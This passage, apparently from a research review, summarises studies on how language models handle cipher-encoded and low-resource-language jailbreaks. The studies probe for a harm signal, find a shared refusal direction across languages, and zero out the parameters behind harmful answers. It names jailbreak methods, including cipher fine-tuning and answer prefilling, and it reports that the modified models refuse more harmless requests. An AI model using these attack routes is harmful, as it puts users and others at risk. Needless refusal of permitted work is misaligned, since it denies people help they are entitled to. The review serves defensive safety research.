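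*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports a stronger result for models that had learned ciphers through fine-tuning. Its probes detected harmful use with over 99% accuracy, even in families of ciphers they weren't trained on. Harm was detectable along at least 100 separate directions, so a single direction could miss much of the signal. However, the benchmark tests the ciphers only with harmful requests, so some of the accuracy could come from recognizing enciphered text rather than harm.

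Another approach intervenes on how a model produces harmful answers, not on how it reads requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* identified parameters that support harmful answers, at most about 0.001% of the model, and set them to zero. Harmfulness scores then fell sharply under several jailbreaks, including one that writes the opening of the model's answer for it. Removing parameters identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech, so different harmful answers seem to depend on some of the same parameters. If harmful answers to encoded requests also depend on them, removing them should help against encodings that safety training missed. The modified models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, so producing harm and recognizing it are at least partly separate. They also refused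 more harmless requests, but more frequent refusal does not explain the whole effect, because harmfulness scores fell sharply even in models that could no longer refuse.

### What this means for the rival explanations

The shared refusal direction is evidence against a strict version of mismatched generalization, in which each language needs its own refusal mechanism. A weaker version is still plausible, in which many languages share one mechanism but, after safety training, only some kinds of input activate it. The weak signal along the English refusal direction for Hausa and Twi prompts is consistent with this version, but it could also be because the model understands those languages poorly.

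*Minionese* gives some support to the idea that refusal training leaves existing knowledge unused, because probes detected harm in languages where the models often answered. Aziz, Hanif and Koto reached a similar conclusion about low-resource languages. But the probes failed in Yoruba and Zulu, which fits better with too little pretraining, since a model cannot use a distinction it has not learned. Both explanations could be right for different languages.

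If the computational overload explanation is right, the harm signal should fade as a cipher gets harder, while the model can still answer. None of these studies varied a cipher's difficulty while measuring that signal. The lookalike letters are a poor substitute for that test, because the models could mostly decode them and refused too often.
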